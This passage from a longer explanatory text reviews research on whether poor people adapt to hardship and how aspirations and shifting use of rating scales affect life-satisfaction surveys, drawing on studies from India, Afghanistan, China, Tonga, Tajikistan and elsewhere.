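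The slum residents' average ladder rating of 4.27 is below the midpoint, so they were hardly happy peasants. But the general population of Delhi averaged 4.01, and the difference could be due to chance. It is still surprising that the slum residents were only about as discontented as the general population, given how they lived. Slum residents with higher incomes and fewer deprivations gave higher ratings. Nine in ten respondents were women, so the result is weak evidence about men.

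The Gorakhpur figure comes from Venkatesh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Life satisfaction and subjective well-being in urban slums of Gorakhpur, India*. A total of 20 would be neutral, and 25.31 means the average respondent slightly agreed with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life". The survey was part of a larger project on digital health, so the researchers enrolled only people with an Android phone, which probably excluded many of the poorest. The interviewers read the questions out in Hindi from an English original, so respondents may have heard slightly different statements.

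### Rich and poor countries on the ladder

The slum studies involved a few hundred people at most. In 2008, the economist Angus Deaton used the Gallup World Poll to make a much broader comparison of income and well-being around the world, as did Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers in a separate paper. According to Graham, both papers found that a country's average ladder rating rises with the logarithm of its income per person, so an extra thousand dollars goes with a larger difference in rating in a poor country than in a rich one.

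This is hard to reconcile with the idea that poor people generally adapt until they are as satisfied as everyone else. If they did, average ratings would level off at the lowest incomes. Graham explains the low ratings there differently. Gallup's data include many African countries whose economies had stagnated or shrunk, and formerly communist countries that had been through a painful collapse. Falling or unstable incomes may have made people unhappy where low but steady incomes would not have.

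Poverty is also linked to everyday feelings, at least in the United States. Daniel Kahneman and Deaton found that people's feelings on the previous day were closely connected with income at the bottom of the income range, but had little connection with it above about $75,000 a year. Even if poorer Americans had adapted to some extent, they still had bad days.

### Villages with little money

Gallup's national averages can hide communities that live very differently from the rest of their country. For *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (2024), Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues surveyed 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries, including Tuareg in Algeria, Tibetans in China and river communities in the Brazilian Amazon. Most of the people surveyed depended on farming, fishing, herding or foraging, and only 64% of the households received any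 cash during the study period.

Interviewers asked people to rate their overall satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The average across the sites was 6.8, and site averages ranged from 5.1 among farmers in Zimbabwe to 8.6 among farmers in Guatemala. In the 2022 World Happiness Report, which uses Gallup's ladder, no country with an annual income below $4,500 per person averaged more than 5.5, and only countries above $40,000 averaged more than 7.

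Galbraith and colleagues fitted one line to the Gallup countries and another to their own sites. At an income of $1,000 per person, the lines give a rating of about 3.8 for a country and about 7.4 for a small community. The difference of 3.6 points is about as large as the gap often found between rich and poor countries.

People in poor countries can appear much less satisfied than people in rich ones or hardly less satisfied, depending partly on which question a survey asks. The World Values Survey asks about life satisfaction, and in its latest round the average rating was a full point higher than Gallup's ladder average for the same countries. Earlier comparisons also found that the gap between the two surveys was larger at low incomes. Among the countries in the latest World Values Survey round, national income and average life satisfaction were not significantly related.

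Home-grown food and other unpaid goods explain less of the villagers' apparent poverty than one might expect. The villagers produce or gather much of what they use, so their cash incomes make them look poorer than they are. But Galbraith and colleagues had no income records, so they estimated income from the value of shop-bought possessions such as phones and cooking pots, and deliberately chose a method likely to give high figures. Their average estimate was $1,559 per person. An earlier study of similar communities, which counted crops, livestock and forest products, found about $2,174 per adult, which is still very little.

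Where people seemed unfamiliar with numbers, the surveyors showed them a line and asked them to point to their rating. Average ratings were about the same at sites with and without this aid. The surveyors asked about life satisfaction after questions on the household's economic situation and the problems of climate change, an order more likely to lower the ratings than to raise them. However, the sites are not a representative sample of the world's rural poor, because they were chosen for a project on local knowledge of the climate that excluded villages with large aid programmes.

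The poorest sites were less contented on average than the others. At the six sites where people owned less than $50 worth of shop-bought goods each, the mean of the site averages was 5.6, compared with 7.3 at the other 13. Region could explain the gap, since five of those six sites are in sub-Saharan Africa. All six sub-Saharan sites averaged below 6, while five of the six in Latin America averaged 8 or more. Nineteen sites are too few to separate the effect of owning almost nothing from differences between continents in living conditions or in how people answer such questions.

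Differences between the villages accounted for about a third of the variation in individual satisfaction ratings. Once the researchers allowed for these differences, household wealth had no significant relationship with satisfaction. In rural China, by contrast, people who placed their income far below the village average were much less happy. Perceived rank may matter more than possessions, or people may see little difference in rank where nobody has much.

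Galbraith and colleagues suggest that trust, social support and closeness to nature keep people satisfied. They did not measure aspirations, so their survey cannot show whether the villagers had lowered theirs. People may also be satisfied without adapting. Someone who has never wanted a car, for example, has not lowered his ambitions to fit his income. Galbraith and colleagues cite the view that most people are fairly happy by default, and *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* mentions earlier fieldwork that found high satisfaction among Inuit, Maasai and Amish people.

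*Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies, provides some support for this idea. Average life satisfaction was only slightly above neutral, but people who gave positive ratings often did not offer detailed reasons for them. The reasons people did give included health and, less often, social life in all three societies. People who had reconciled themselves to a disappointment might be expected to mention it. But the fact that they didn't is weak evidence, because some people don't like explaining themselves to visitors.

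### Afghanistan

Graham's own research provides the best-known national example of the happy peasant. In *Adaptation amidst Prosperity and Adversity*, Graham (2011) reports that Afghans were as happy as Latin Americans and 20% more likely than Cubans to smile on a given day. She adds in a VoxEU article that their level of happiness was above the world average.

The World Happiness Report gives the opposite impression. Afghanistan came last in every edition from 2020 to 2025. In 2025 its average score was below 2 out of 10, while most Latin American countries averaged around 6 or higher.

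The two results come from different questions. Graham compared reports of happiness and smiling, while the World Happiness Report uses the ladder. An Afghan who is cheerful with his family but knows that his life is far from the best possible could consistently call himself fairly happy and choose the third step.

The samples may also have differed. Graham's interviewers reached only a few women, most of them urban and educated. These women were happier on average than the men, but Graham calls them outliers and suspects the women who were afraid to answer were less happy. If she is right, the true average was lower than the surveyed average.

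Conditions in Afghanistan have also changed since Graham's survey, which took place before 2011 under a foreign-backed government. The Taliban returned to power in August 2021, the economy collapsed, and the new government barred women from most work and education. But the change of government cannot account for the whole contrast. Afghanistan's ladder average was already well below Latin America's around the time of Graham's survey, so the question asked must explain some of the contrast.

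The later decline is also evidence that people cannot get used to everything. Afghans had lived with war and poverty for decades, yet their ratings fell as life became worse. Full adaptation would have kept the ratings roughly level.

### Getting used to poverty

A one-time survey can find contented poor people without showing how they came to be content. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2016), by Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi, used a long-running German panel to follow people into poverty. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor and showed little sign of recovering while they remained poor.

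This is strong evidence against the idea that people learn to be content after a few years of hardship. It fits Stutzer's finding that Swiss people who had once been richer still named high incomes as sufficient. But the Germans were poor by the standards of a rich country and had usually been better off before. The study compares people with their own earlier selves, so it provides no evidence about someone like Rosa, who has been poor since birth.

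Gains in life satisfaction can fade even among the very poor. In *The Half-Life of Happiness* (2018), Sebastian Galiani, Paul Gertler and Raimundo Undurraga studied slum families in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. A charity offered simple new houses and chose by lottery which families would get them first. Those families became considerably more satisfied with their lives than the others, but most of this advantage later disappeared.

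Because of the lottery, differences in temperament or ambition cannot explain the result. The houses caused the rise in satisfaction, and something about living in them caused the fall. The families may have stopped noticing the dry floor, or they may have started to want a kitchen. A government that surveyed them only after the gain had faded might conclude that the houses had done little good, even if the children still had dry beds.

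Graham finds that how well people adapt depends on the kind of hardship. In her research with Eduardo Lora and Lucas Higuera on Latin America, people who had difficulty moving about or looking after themselves were almost as satisfied as others, while pain and anxiety were linked to much lower satisfaction. She concludes that people can get used to unpleasant certainties, but not to uncertainty. But anxiety is itself a form of unhappiness, so its close link with dissatisfaction proves little about adaptation.

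She and Soumya Chattopadhyay also studied crime. They estimated how likely each Latin American respondent was to be a victim, beyond what age, income, sex and place of residence would predict, and used this to gauge how common crime was around the person. Where crime was more common, victims' happiness suffered less. People may come to expect crime, or feel less ashamed of being victims when many others are too. Either way, a rise in crime would lower the satisfaction score by less than the number of new victims would suggest.

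Graham's evidence that a whole country can adapt is weaker. In a daily Gallup survey, the average American ladder rating fell from 6.94 before the financial crisis to 6.19 in November 2008. It reached 7.15 the following June, although living standards were still lower than before the crisis. Graham attributes the recovery to the end of uncertainty. But Deaton later found that asking people political questions before the ladder question lowered their ratings by more than the crisis had. Gallup changed its questions during this period, which may explain some of the apparent recovery.

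### Unhappy growth

Graham's frustrated achievers have a counterpart among countries. Lora and colleagues analysed Gallup data from 122 countries and found, as others had, that people in richer countries were happier. But among countries with the same income per person, people were less happy where the economy was growing. Graham and Lora called this the "paradox of unhappy growth". When the researchers divided the countries at the median growth rate, they found the effect only in the faster-growing half.

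Other researchers found weaker evidence that economic growth reduces happiness. Graham reports that Stevenson and Wolfers found no significant effect of growth in general, but a strong negative one in the early years of economic miracles such as those of Ireland and South Korea. Deaton found that the effect largely disappeared once he allowed for differences between regions, because Africa and Russia were growing fast and their people were unusually unhappy. That unhappiness may have begun before the growth. Graham and Chattopadhyay found mostly negative but insignificant effects in Latin America.

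Wolfers and the economist Charles Kenny pointed out that the result could appear even if growth makes everyone happier. Suppose a country's happiness depends on its present income and, to a lesser extent, on its income five years ago, perhaps because past income paid for today's houses and schools:

*W = a* ln(income now) *+ b* ln(income five years ago)

*W* is the average rating, and *a* and *b* are both positive. If growth is the difference between the two logarithms, the same equation can be written as

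*W = (a + b)* ln(income now) *− b* (growth)

Growth now has a negative coefficient, even though growth does no harm in the first equation. Among countries with the same income today, the one that grew fastest over the past five years was the poorest at the start, and the negative coefficient reflects the lasting effects of that poverty.

Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.2, and income per person has risen from 9,000 to 10,000 in one country and from 5,000 to 10,000 in another. The second country's rating is 0.12 points lower, so a researcher comparing the two would find unhappy growth. But if the second country had stayed at 5,000, its rating would be another 0.35 points lower. Its people have gained from growth, but their rating hasn't caught up with the first country's.

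Graham accepts this as a possible reading but thinks that insecurity and rising inequality also make fast growth unpleasant. The 122-country comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations or show who is unhappy. The low ratings in a booming economy might come from people whose incomes have not grown at all, in which case they would not be evidence about frustrated achievers.

Following one country over time avoids the problem that Wolfers and Kenny identified, because their equation implies that ratings should rise as the country grows. China is a good test. Knight and Gunatilaka (2014), in *Subjective Well-being and Social Evaluation in a Poor Country*, report that between 1995 and 2007 real household income per person grew by 6.3% a year in the countryside, enough to double it, and by 8.3% a year in the cities, enough to raise it to about two and a half times its former level.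 Yet average life satisfaction in the World Values Survey fell from 6.83 to 6.76, and it also fell slightly in two other surveys that covered parts of the period.

These figures show that the Chinese did not become more satisfied as the economy grew, but they don't show a noticeable decline in satisfaction. During those years, state enterprises also dismissed large numbers of workers, and the new system of unemployment benefits was unreliable. If higher incomes raised satisfaction while insecurity lowered it, the average could have stayed level without any change in aspirations.

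### Migrants in Chinese cities

By 2002, more than 130 million people had probably moved from the Chinese countryside to its cities. These migrants resemble Graham's frustrated achievers more closely than whole countries do, because they raised their own incomes by moving. In *Aspirations, Adaptation and Subjective Well-Being of Rural-Urban Migrants in China*, Knight and Gunatilaka (2008) asked why migrant households were nevertheless less happy than rural ones. They proposed that migrants do not foresee how much their aspirations will rise in the city.

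They used the same 2002 household survey as in their study of villagers' aspirations. It also covered migrants and registered city residents, and interviewers asked all three groups, "How happy are you nowadays?" Scores ranged from 0 (not at all happy) to 4 (very happy). Villagers averaged 2.67, while city residents averaged about 2.5, although their incomes were 3.1 times as high. Migrants had the lowest average, 0.31 points below villagers and 0.11 below city residents.

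Migrants would need a very large raise to become as happy as the villagers through higher pay alone. Knight and Gunatilaka's basic estimate was that doubling a migrant's income raises happiness by 0.13 points, which implies that income would have to increase fivefold. When they used instrumental variables for income, they estimated a gain of 0.35 points, which implies that slightly less than a doubling would be enough. The true figure is uncertain, but on either estimate, money alone did little to make up for whatever the migrants disliked about their lives.

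Several findings suggest that migrants compared themselves with city residents. Migrants were less happy in provinces where registered city residents were richer, and the effect was stronger among those who had been in the city for more than seven and a half years. Their lower incomes and lower position among city households accounted for the whole happiness gap between them and city residents. Over two-thirds of the unhappy migrants blamed their low income, though they earned more than the average villager.

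The gap in happiness between migrants and villagers is harder to explain, because migrants' higher incomes should have made them happier. Knight and Gunatilaka found that the gap came largely from how happiness was related to expected income. Relative to people who expected no change in income over the next five years, migrants who expected a change were less happy than villagers who expected the same change. They took this as a sign that migrants' aspirations were higher relative to their incomes. But the survey asked only rural households what minimum income they needed, so it contains no direct measure of migrants' aspirations.

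Hard conditions are an obvious alternative explanation for migrants' unhappiness. China's household registration system denied migrants many of the rights and benefits of registered city residents. A woman who sleeps in a dormitory and cannot enrol her son in the local school could be miserable without high aspirations. Migrants who disliked their jobs, feared losing them or saw discrimination against migrants were less happy.

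Unhappy people may also be more likely to migrate. Knight and Gunatilaka tested this by calculating how much happier or unhappier each migrant was than his or her circumstances predicted. They reasoned that migrants who had always been unhappy would have no special reason to prefer the country. But migrants who were happier than predicted were much more likely to say that city life made them happier than rural life, so they concluded that the unexplained unhappiness had developed after the move. The test is not decisive, because a person who has always been gloomy may blame wherever he lives.

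### The Tongan visa lottery

A better test would compare migrants with non-migrants who were equally keen to leave. New Zealand made this possible by holding a lottery for residence visas among people from Tonga. *Miserable Migrants?* (2015), by Steven Stillman and co-authors, compared winners who had moved with applicants who had lost. Because the lottery picked winners at random, the restlessness that leads people to apply should have been equally common in both groups.

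The migrants' earnings rose enormously, their mental health improved, and they were more likely than the losers to consider their income adequate. But they reported being less happy. Because Stillman and co-authors had removed the effect of selection, this is the best evidence that people can report less happiness after their economic circumstances greatly improve.

Higher aspirations may not have caused the decline. The migrants had left behind relatives, a familiar language and a warm climate. Higher aspirations should have made their income seem less adequate, not more. The migrants may also have used the answer scale differently once they lived among New Zealanders.

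The study also tested memory directly by asking the migrants to compare their lives with how they had been before the move. They said that their welfare had risen, but they rated it no higher than applicants who had lost the lottery rated theirs. The migrants thus overstated their progress when looking back, as Easterlin's theory predicts for people who judge the past by new and higher standards.

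This is the opposite of what Graham and Pettinato found in Peru and Russia, where many people whose incomes had risen said they were worse off. The Tongans had moved to a much richer economy, a change that was perhaps impossible to overlook. A Peruvian family recovering from a recession had less obvious evidence of progress and may also have made less of it.

### Where the contented and the frustrated remain

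The evidence for happy peasants is strongest when surveys ask about life satisfaction, and among people in settled communities. Happy peasants are common in rural China and in many of the Latin American and Asian villages that Galbraith and colleagues visited. They are much less common when surveys use the ladder question, on which poor countries still have the lowest averages, and among people who used to be better off. Lowered aspirations are one possible reason for their contentment, but no study has shown that they are the main one. Family, trust and a reliable supply of food would also make people content, and contentment is a reasonable response to having them.

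The evidence from Tonga for the frustrated achiever is stronger in one respect, because it shows a change in the same kind of person, caused by a move that made them richer. But it supports a narrower claim than Graham's, that migrants who become better off can report being less happy while also reporting that they have made progress.

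## Changed feelings or changed use of the scale, 2010–2026

The Tongan migrants rated their welfare no higher than the losers of the visa lottery rated theirs, but remembered their welfare before the move as three-quarters of a step lower. They may have felt no richer because their aspirations had risen, or they may have felt richer but become stricter about what each step meant. Conversely, poor people who give high ratings may be content with their lives, or they may simply require less for a high rating.

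Suppose three people each rated their life satisfaction at 5 in 2020 and 8 in 2025. Mariam had a bad knee that kept her from working, and a surgeon repaired it. Joseph still rents the same two rooms. In 2020 he was ashamed that he didn't own a house, but he has given up the idea and now enjoys his evenings. Leila's life and feelings haven't changed. In 2020 she took 10 to mean the life of a rich family on television, and now she takes it to mean the best life anyone in her street could have.

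| | Conditions | Satisfaction | Meaning of the numbers | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mariam | Better | Higher | Same | 5, then 8 |
| Joseph | Same | Higher | Same | 5, then 8 |
| Leila | Same | Same | Changed | 5, then 8 |

Easterlin's and Stutzer's reasoning treats the survey answer as if it were satisfaction itself. Separating the two takes one more term:

*R = S + k*

*R* is the satisfaction score a person gives, *S* is how satisfied they are, and *k* is how generously they turn satisfaction into a score. *R* rose equally for Mariam, Joseph and Leila. Mariam's *S* rose because her conditions improved. Joseph's rose because his aspiration fell, and philosophers can argue about whether that gain should count. Leila's *S* stayed the same while her *k* rose by three, which is a scale shift.

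In real cases, the two kinds of change are often hard to separate. Leila may begin to feel better once she stops comparing her life with television, in which case both *S* and *k* have risen. Leah McClimans and colleagues describe a man in the early stages of chemotherapy who told an interviewer that his illness limited his hobbies "quite a bit", because gardening had become very difficult. Four weeks later he could no longer garden at all, but he had taken up reading and answered "a little". He may have discovered that he liked reading, or he may have stopped thinking of gardening when he heard the word "hobbies".

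### Rating imaginary households

Researchers can look for differences in how people use a scale with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people or households that every respondent rates on the same scale. The political scientist Gary King and his co-authors used them for questions about health and political influence. According to the World Bank's *Living Standards Measurement Study*, researchers there adapted the method to economic welfare and tried it in Tajikistan, Guatemala and Tanzania.

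The Tajik survey described four families. Family A eats meat only on very special occasions, can partly heat one room in winter and needs its children to work. Family B eats meat once or twice a week and heats several rooms. Family C eats meat every day and has a warm home, and all its children finish secondary school. Family D eats whatever it likes, owns a good car and rents land to others. The interviewer asked respondents to place each family on a six-step ladder from the poorest to the rich, and then to place their own household.

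To correct the answers, the researcher ignores the step numbers and records only where the household stands relative to the four families. A household below Family A gets a 1, one level with A gets a 2, one between A and B gets a 3, and so on up to 9 for a household above D. The answers below are invented.

| | Zarina, in a mountain village | Rustam, in the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 2 | 1 |
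| Family B | 4 | 2 |
| Family C | 5 | 3 |
| Family D | 6 | 5 |
| Own household | 4 | 3 |
| Corrected position, 1–9 | 4 (level with B) | 6 (level with C) |

Zarina's own rating is a step higher than Rustam's, but she thinks her household is like Family B, while he thinks his is like the better-off Family C, so the correction ranks him above her. The corrected scores only rank people, so the difference between a 4 and a 6 has no fixed size.

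The method works only if everyone forms the same idea of how well off each imaginary family is, so that different ratings reflect only different uses of the scale. People must also use the scale the same way for these families as for themselves. If Zarina rates the families generously and herself strictly, the correction will place her too low.

The correction requires everyone to judge the families alike, which is a serious problem for life satisfaction because judgements of a life depend on aspirations. Suppose a survey asks Joseph how satisfied he would be with the life of a family renting two rooms. In 2020 he rates both the family's life and his own at 5. By 2025 he no longer cares about owning a house, so he rates both at 8, and the correction removes an improvement he really felt. Leila would give the family the same two ratings, and in her case the correction would be right. If Joseph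 instead answered for most people, who he thinks would still hate living in two rooms, he would keep the family at 5 and the correction would preserve his gain. The researcher can't tell from the ratings whether Joseph answered for himself or for most people.

### A test among the Tajik poor

A ladder of economic position avoids some of this difficulty, since people can agree that a family is poor even if they disagree about how much that matters. In *Frame-of-reference bias in subjective welfare* (2012), the World Bank economists Beegle, Himelein and Ravallion used the Tajik survey to test whether poor people overrate their economic position because they have seen little wealth. Their working paper *Frame-of-Reference Bias in Subjective Welfare Regressions* (2009) gives the full results.

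They illustrate the worry with three people who rate their wealth from 1 to 3. A poor woman has only seen people between the bottom and the middle, and a rich man knows only people between the middle and the top. Each feels average among the people they know, so both might answer 2. The third person, who is in the middle, would also answer 2, and a survey would then find no link between wealth and the answers.

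The survey covered 4,860 households in 2007, when income per person in Tajikistan was $430 a year. Beegle and colleagues dropped the 89 households that ranked the families in an unexpected order. Among the rest, 55% of households below the national poverty line put themselves on the third step or higher, and 19% of the richest tenth chose one of the two lowest steps.

People used the ladder differently. Almost a third of respondents put Family A above the bottom step, although the researchers had written it to represent extreme poverty. These respondents also rated their own households higher. The average was 2.95 for those who put Family A on the second step and 3.12 for those who put it on the third, compared with 2.64 for those who put it on the first. Some people seem to have rated every household generously, but they did not reliably spend more or less than other respondents.

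Richer respondents rated the better-off families, C and D, higher than poorer respondents did. This runs slightly against the theory, which predicts that a villager who has seen little wealth will be more impressed by a warm house and meat every day. However, people with small plots of land rated Family A higher than others did, as the theory predicts.

Adding the vignette ratings changed the estimated link between spending and perceived position very little, from 0.630 to 0.631, or from 0.727 to 0.736 after the researchers allowed for education, work, region and other household characteristics. When they replaced the answers with corrected positions from 1 to 9, the estimate fell from 0.560 to 0.466. It should have risen if the poor had been overrating themselves. But the fall doesn't show that the rich were overrating themselves, because the corrected measure combines five answers and includes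 the errors in each.

Those errors may be large. Interviewers asked respondents about their own household both before and after the vignettes, and a quarter gave a different answer the second time. Their first answers matched their spending slightly better, so thinking about four clearly described families did not make people better judges of their own position.

Ravallion, Himelein and Beegle (2016), in *Can Subjective Questions on Economic Welfare Be Trusted?*, reached a similar conclusion with data from Tajikistan, Guatemala and Tanzania. Differences in scale use had little effect on the estimated links between living conditions and people's answers, but they cast considerable doubt on the share of people who count as poor by their own rating. For example, if three in ten rich people and three in ten poor people rate themselves one step too high, both averages rise by 0.3 and the gap between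 them stays the same. But a count of the poor people above a certain step will include some who are there only because they rate themselves generously.

If people use life satisfaction scales the same way, the finding that richer people are more satisfied is fairly reliable, but any figure for how many of the poor are happy is not. Comparisons between countries may also be less reliable than comparisons within them. When Viola Angelini and colleagues used vignettes to correct life satisfaction ratings in ten European countries for differences in how people use the scale, Denmark fell from first place to fifth.

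### Habits with numbers

People also differ in how they spread their answers over a scale, whatever the subject. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) measures this by adding calibration questions that should have the same objective answer for everyone. In a piece of the same title, The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research papers, describes two corrections, one for where a person centres their answers and one for how widely they spread them.

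Suppose two grey squares have an agreed darkness of 2 and 8 out of 10. Tom rates them 2 and 8, and Marta rates them 5 and 8. Marta's ratings are three points apart instead of six, and they fit the formula 4 + ½ × (agreed value). She rates her own life at 6, which becomes 4 when the formula is reversed. Tom rates his at 5, which needs no correction. Marta's corrected rating is therefore lower than Tom's, although her original rating was higher.

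Benjamin and colleagues studied about 3,350 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, and found substantial differences in scale use that were related to demographic characteristics. Two specialists rated the paper highly in The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), but Benjamin and colleagues describe it as an interim version and plan to revise it.

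Researchers can use ratings of grey squares to detect a habit of avoiding low numbers, but not to tell whether a respondent's 10 stands for a television family or a neighbour. Leila could rate the squares identically in 2020 and 2025 even if her idea of a 10 for her life had changed. Benjamin and colleagues also measure scale use separately for particular aspects of well-being, which should come closer to her case. But the more a question resembles a judgement of a life, the more aspirations can affect the answer.

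Some people use only part of the scale, often just round values such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does this, and that ignoring the habit has led researchers to underestimate the effect of income on well-being. In Tajikistan, by contrast, differences in scale use barely affected the link with spending. The Tajik ladder had only six steps, which gave people less reason to simplify it. In a July 2026 draft, *Does life-satisfaction inequality measure societal inequality?*, Barrington-Leigh argues that the same habit distorts measures of inequality in life satisfaction.

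### Asking people to remember

The long-running panels that economists use rarely include vignettes or calibration questions, but many include a question about whether people are more or less satisfied than they used to be. Suppose a woman answers 6 two years in a row but says in the second year that she has become more satisfied. She may now need to feel more satisfied to answer 6. She may also have moved from 5.6 to 6.4 and rounded both to 6, or she may remember the previous year as worse than it was.

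In *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, Kaiser (2021) infers changes in people's scale use from their memories of past wellbeing. In British panel data, he found that people whose satisfaction rises usually become stricter in their scoring, while those whose satisfaction falls usually become more lenient. Unemployment and the death of a spouse seemed to have particularly strong effects. If losing a job lowers a man's satisfaction by two points and he becomes half a point more lenient, his answer falls by only a point and a half. Surveys would then understate the effects of both misfortune and improvement, and some apparent adaptation to either would be a change in how people use the scale.

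This conclusion depends on how accurately people remember their past satisfaction. Prati studied more than 27,000 people in the same British panel. Over 12 years, they had reported whether they were more, less or equally satisfied compared with the year before. Their answers often contradicted their yearly ratings, and he found that features of the scale alone could not explain this, because some people were also misremembering. The inconsistencies that Kaiser attributes to scale use could therefore be partly due to errors of memory.

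The corrected American series that Prati and Senik published in 2026, which relies on people's later ratings of their past lives, has the same weakness. Suppose the average rating is 6 in both 2000 and 2005, but in 2005 people say their lives in 2000 deserved a 5. If they remember correctly and rate both years by the standard of 2005, life has improved by one point even though the average hasn't changed. But Prati and Senik had found in their study of four countries that people tend to overstate their improvement. If people overstate it by 0.3 points in every five-year comparison, a series that links ten such comparisons will overstate the total improvement by three points.

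If Easterlin was right that people judge the past by their present aspirations, even a perfect memory of past circumstances would not show whether their feelings or their use of the scale had changed. For example, a family whose income and aspirations have both doubled might feel as satisfied as before and answer 5 both times, but now rate its old life a 3. A researcher who attributes the gap to a scale shift would wrongly conclude that the family's satisfaction had risen by two points.

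Prati and Senik apply their model to other puzzles, including why life evaluations stayed stable during the COVID-19 pandemic and why Ukrainians have continued to report similar levels of life satisfaction despite the war. In a war, the best possible life at the top of the ladder is much poorer, so a woman in Kharkiv could be worse off in every way that matters to her and still choose the same number. But she might also have come to expect so little that a quiet night satisfies her as much as a holiday once did.

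### Fabian's case against welfare analysis

Mark Fabian, a well-being researcher at the University of Warwick, asked 278 master's students and 1,050 Australians to draw a line showing how satisfied they had been with life over the past ten years. They also rated their present satisfaction from 1 to 10 and gave the rating they thought they would have given ten years earlier. The drawing and the earlier rating both depend on memory, so he reasoned that poor memory should affect both in the same way and could not explain a difference between them.

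The lines the students drew rose by 2.6 points on average, but their ratings rose by only 1.2. In the national sample the figures were 0.3 and 0.1. Fabian classed 82 people, about 6% of respondents, as possible cases of scale shift because their lines moved a long way while their ratings hardly moved. Another 98 people drew lines that moved in the opposite direction to their ratings. The two groups together made up 13.6% of respondents.

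The result shows that people can describe a large improvement in their lives without reflecting it in their numerical ratings. Fabian acknowledges that the data can't prove that scales shifted, because he didn't ask what people's numbers meant. Every respondent also gave all their answers in one session, and some of those whose line and ratings disagreed may have been careless. One step on some people's scales may also represent a large change.

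His argument about policy depends only on whether scale shifts differ between policies, not on how common they are. Suppose a government can pay for knee operations or for a course that teaches people to expect less. The operations raise patients' satisfaction by two points, but patients also start to rate the same level of satisfaction one point lower. The course raises satisfaction by one point and does not change how people use the scale. Both raise ratings by one point, and the course is cheaper. A government that compared costs with changes in ratings would therefore choose the course, even though the operations raise satisfaction twice as much.

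The shift can also build up as life improves. Someone who answers 8 and expects further good years may hesitate to use up the last two numbers. She can go on answering 8 even as it comes to stand for a better life each time. Fabian thinks this could help explain why it is so hard for rich countries to raise their averages above 8.

Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, interviewed people at length about how they chose their answers. The newer version, *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement*, covers 100 residents of the United Kingdom. It supports earlier findings that the scales do measure life satisfaction. But it also reports that people did not treat the steps as equal in size, that the same number meant different things to different people, and that major shocks seemed to change what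 a number meant to the same person. Many respondents did not use the top of the scale at all. Such interviews are good evidence that scale shifts happen, but people's accounts of their own reasoning can't establish how much of a national trend those shifts explain.

### Telling Joseph from Leila

Neither a single rating nor a series of ratings can distinguish the three cases. Records of health, housing and income separate Mariam from the other two. It is much harder to tell Joseph, who feels better because he wants less, from Leila, who feels the same but gives a different number.

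One way to tell changed feelings from changed use of the scale would be to ask people what each number means to them. Fabian (2021), in *Measuring Scale Norming in Longitudinal Life Satisfaction Reporting*, proposed that respondents describe every point on their scale and see those descriptions again in later surveys. Leila would be reminded that her 10 once described the life of a family on television, and could rate her own life by that standard again. The paper did not report a finished study, and some people might revise their answers merely to seem consistent.

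Questions about aspirations would also help. Stutzer asked Swiss residents what income was sufficient, and researchers could ask Joseph at both dates what kind of home he would consider good enough. The most informative survey would take several measures from the same people before and after a change.

| Measured in 2020 and 2025 | Mariam | Joseph | Leila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, housing and income | Better | Same | Same |
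| Home or income regarded as enough | Same | Lower | Same |
| Description of a life rated 10 | Same | Same, or more modest | More modest |
| Rating of a described household | Same | Same, or higher | Higher |

The entries in Joseph's row are uncertain because he may leave the house out of his description of a perfect life once he no longer wants one. He would then resemble Leila on both measures of scale use, and only his lower aspiration would distinguish him from her. If Leila's aspirations fell too, researchers could not tell from the survey how much of her higher answer came from feeling better.

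A lottery can show that a change in conditions caused a difference in answers, but not whether people's feelings changed or only their use of the scale. When the ratings of the Latin American slum families fell back after they won new houses, the families may have still enjoyed the houses but become stricter in their ratings. The researchers would have had a much better chance of telling which had happened if, at each visit, they had asked both winners and losers to rate the same imaginary families and to say what sort of house was good enough.

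## What high and low aspirations lead people to do, 2004–2026

Joseph feels better since he gave up the idea of owning a house, but he may also have stopped saving for one. People use aspirations both as standards for judging their lives and as goals. The satisfaction equation includes only the standard, so in it lowering an aspiration is pure gain. But people's goals also affect how long they keep a child in school, whether they borrow or move away, and what they demand from their government. If they attempt less because they want less, they may be more satisfied today but worse off in ten years.

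### Maps, windows and gaps

In *The Capacity to Aspire*, the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai (2004) described aspiring as a capacity that people learn from their culture and strengthen with practice. He compared it to reading a map, which richer people have done more often. A lawyer's daughter who wants to be a doctor can ask an uncle which exams to take, and she has watched a cousin fail one and pass it the next year. A labourer's daughter may want to be a doctor just as much but not know anyone who has taken the first step. She may give up a career she could have reached, unlike Elster's fox, whose grapes were out of reach.

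The economist Debraj Ray turned this idea into a theory. Ray (2003), in *Aspirations, Poverty and Economic Change*, grew out of his comments on Appadurai's paper at a World Bank conference. Ray argued that people form aspirations by looking at the lives of others who seem similar enough to be relevant, a group he called their aspirations window. What drives effort, in his account, is the aspiration gap, or the distance between what people aspire to and what they have. A presentation published by Brookings (2018) expresses the gap as a share of the aspiration:

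*gap = (aspired level − actual level) / aspired level*

A family that has 60 and hopes for 100 has a gap of 0.4. If it hopes for 600, the gap is 0.9, and if it is content with 60, the gap is zero. Ray expects little effort when the gap is zero, because the family has nothing to work for, and when the gap is 0.9, because the family has no realistic way of reaching 600.

People's aspirations therefore depend heavily on whom they can see around them. In a village with a landless labourer, a farmer with one cow, a farmer with a pump and a shopkeeper, everyone can see someone slightly better off. If the village has only labourers and one landlord, the labourers may ignore him and aspire to very little, or compare themselves with him and despair. EDI's *Aspirations in Economics* (2019), a brief from a research programme on institutions and development, explains that both reactions keep people poor.

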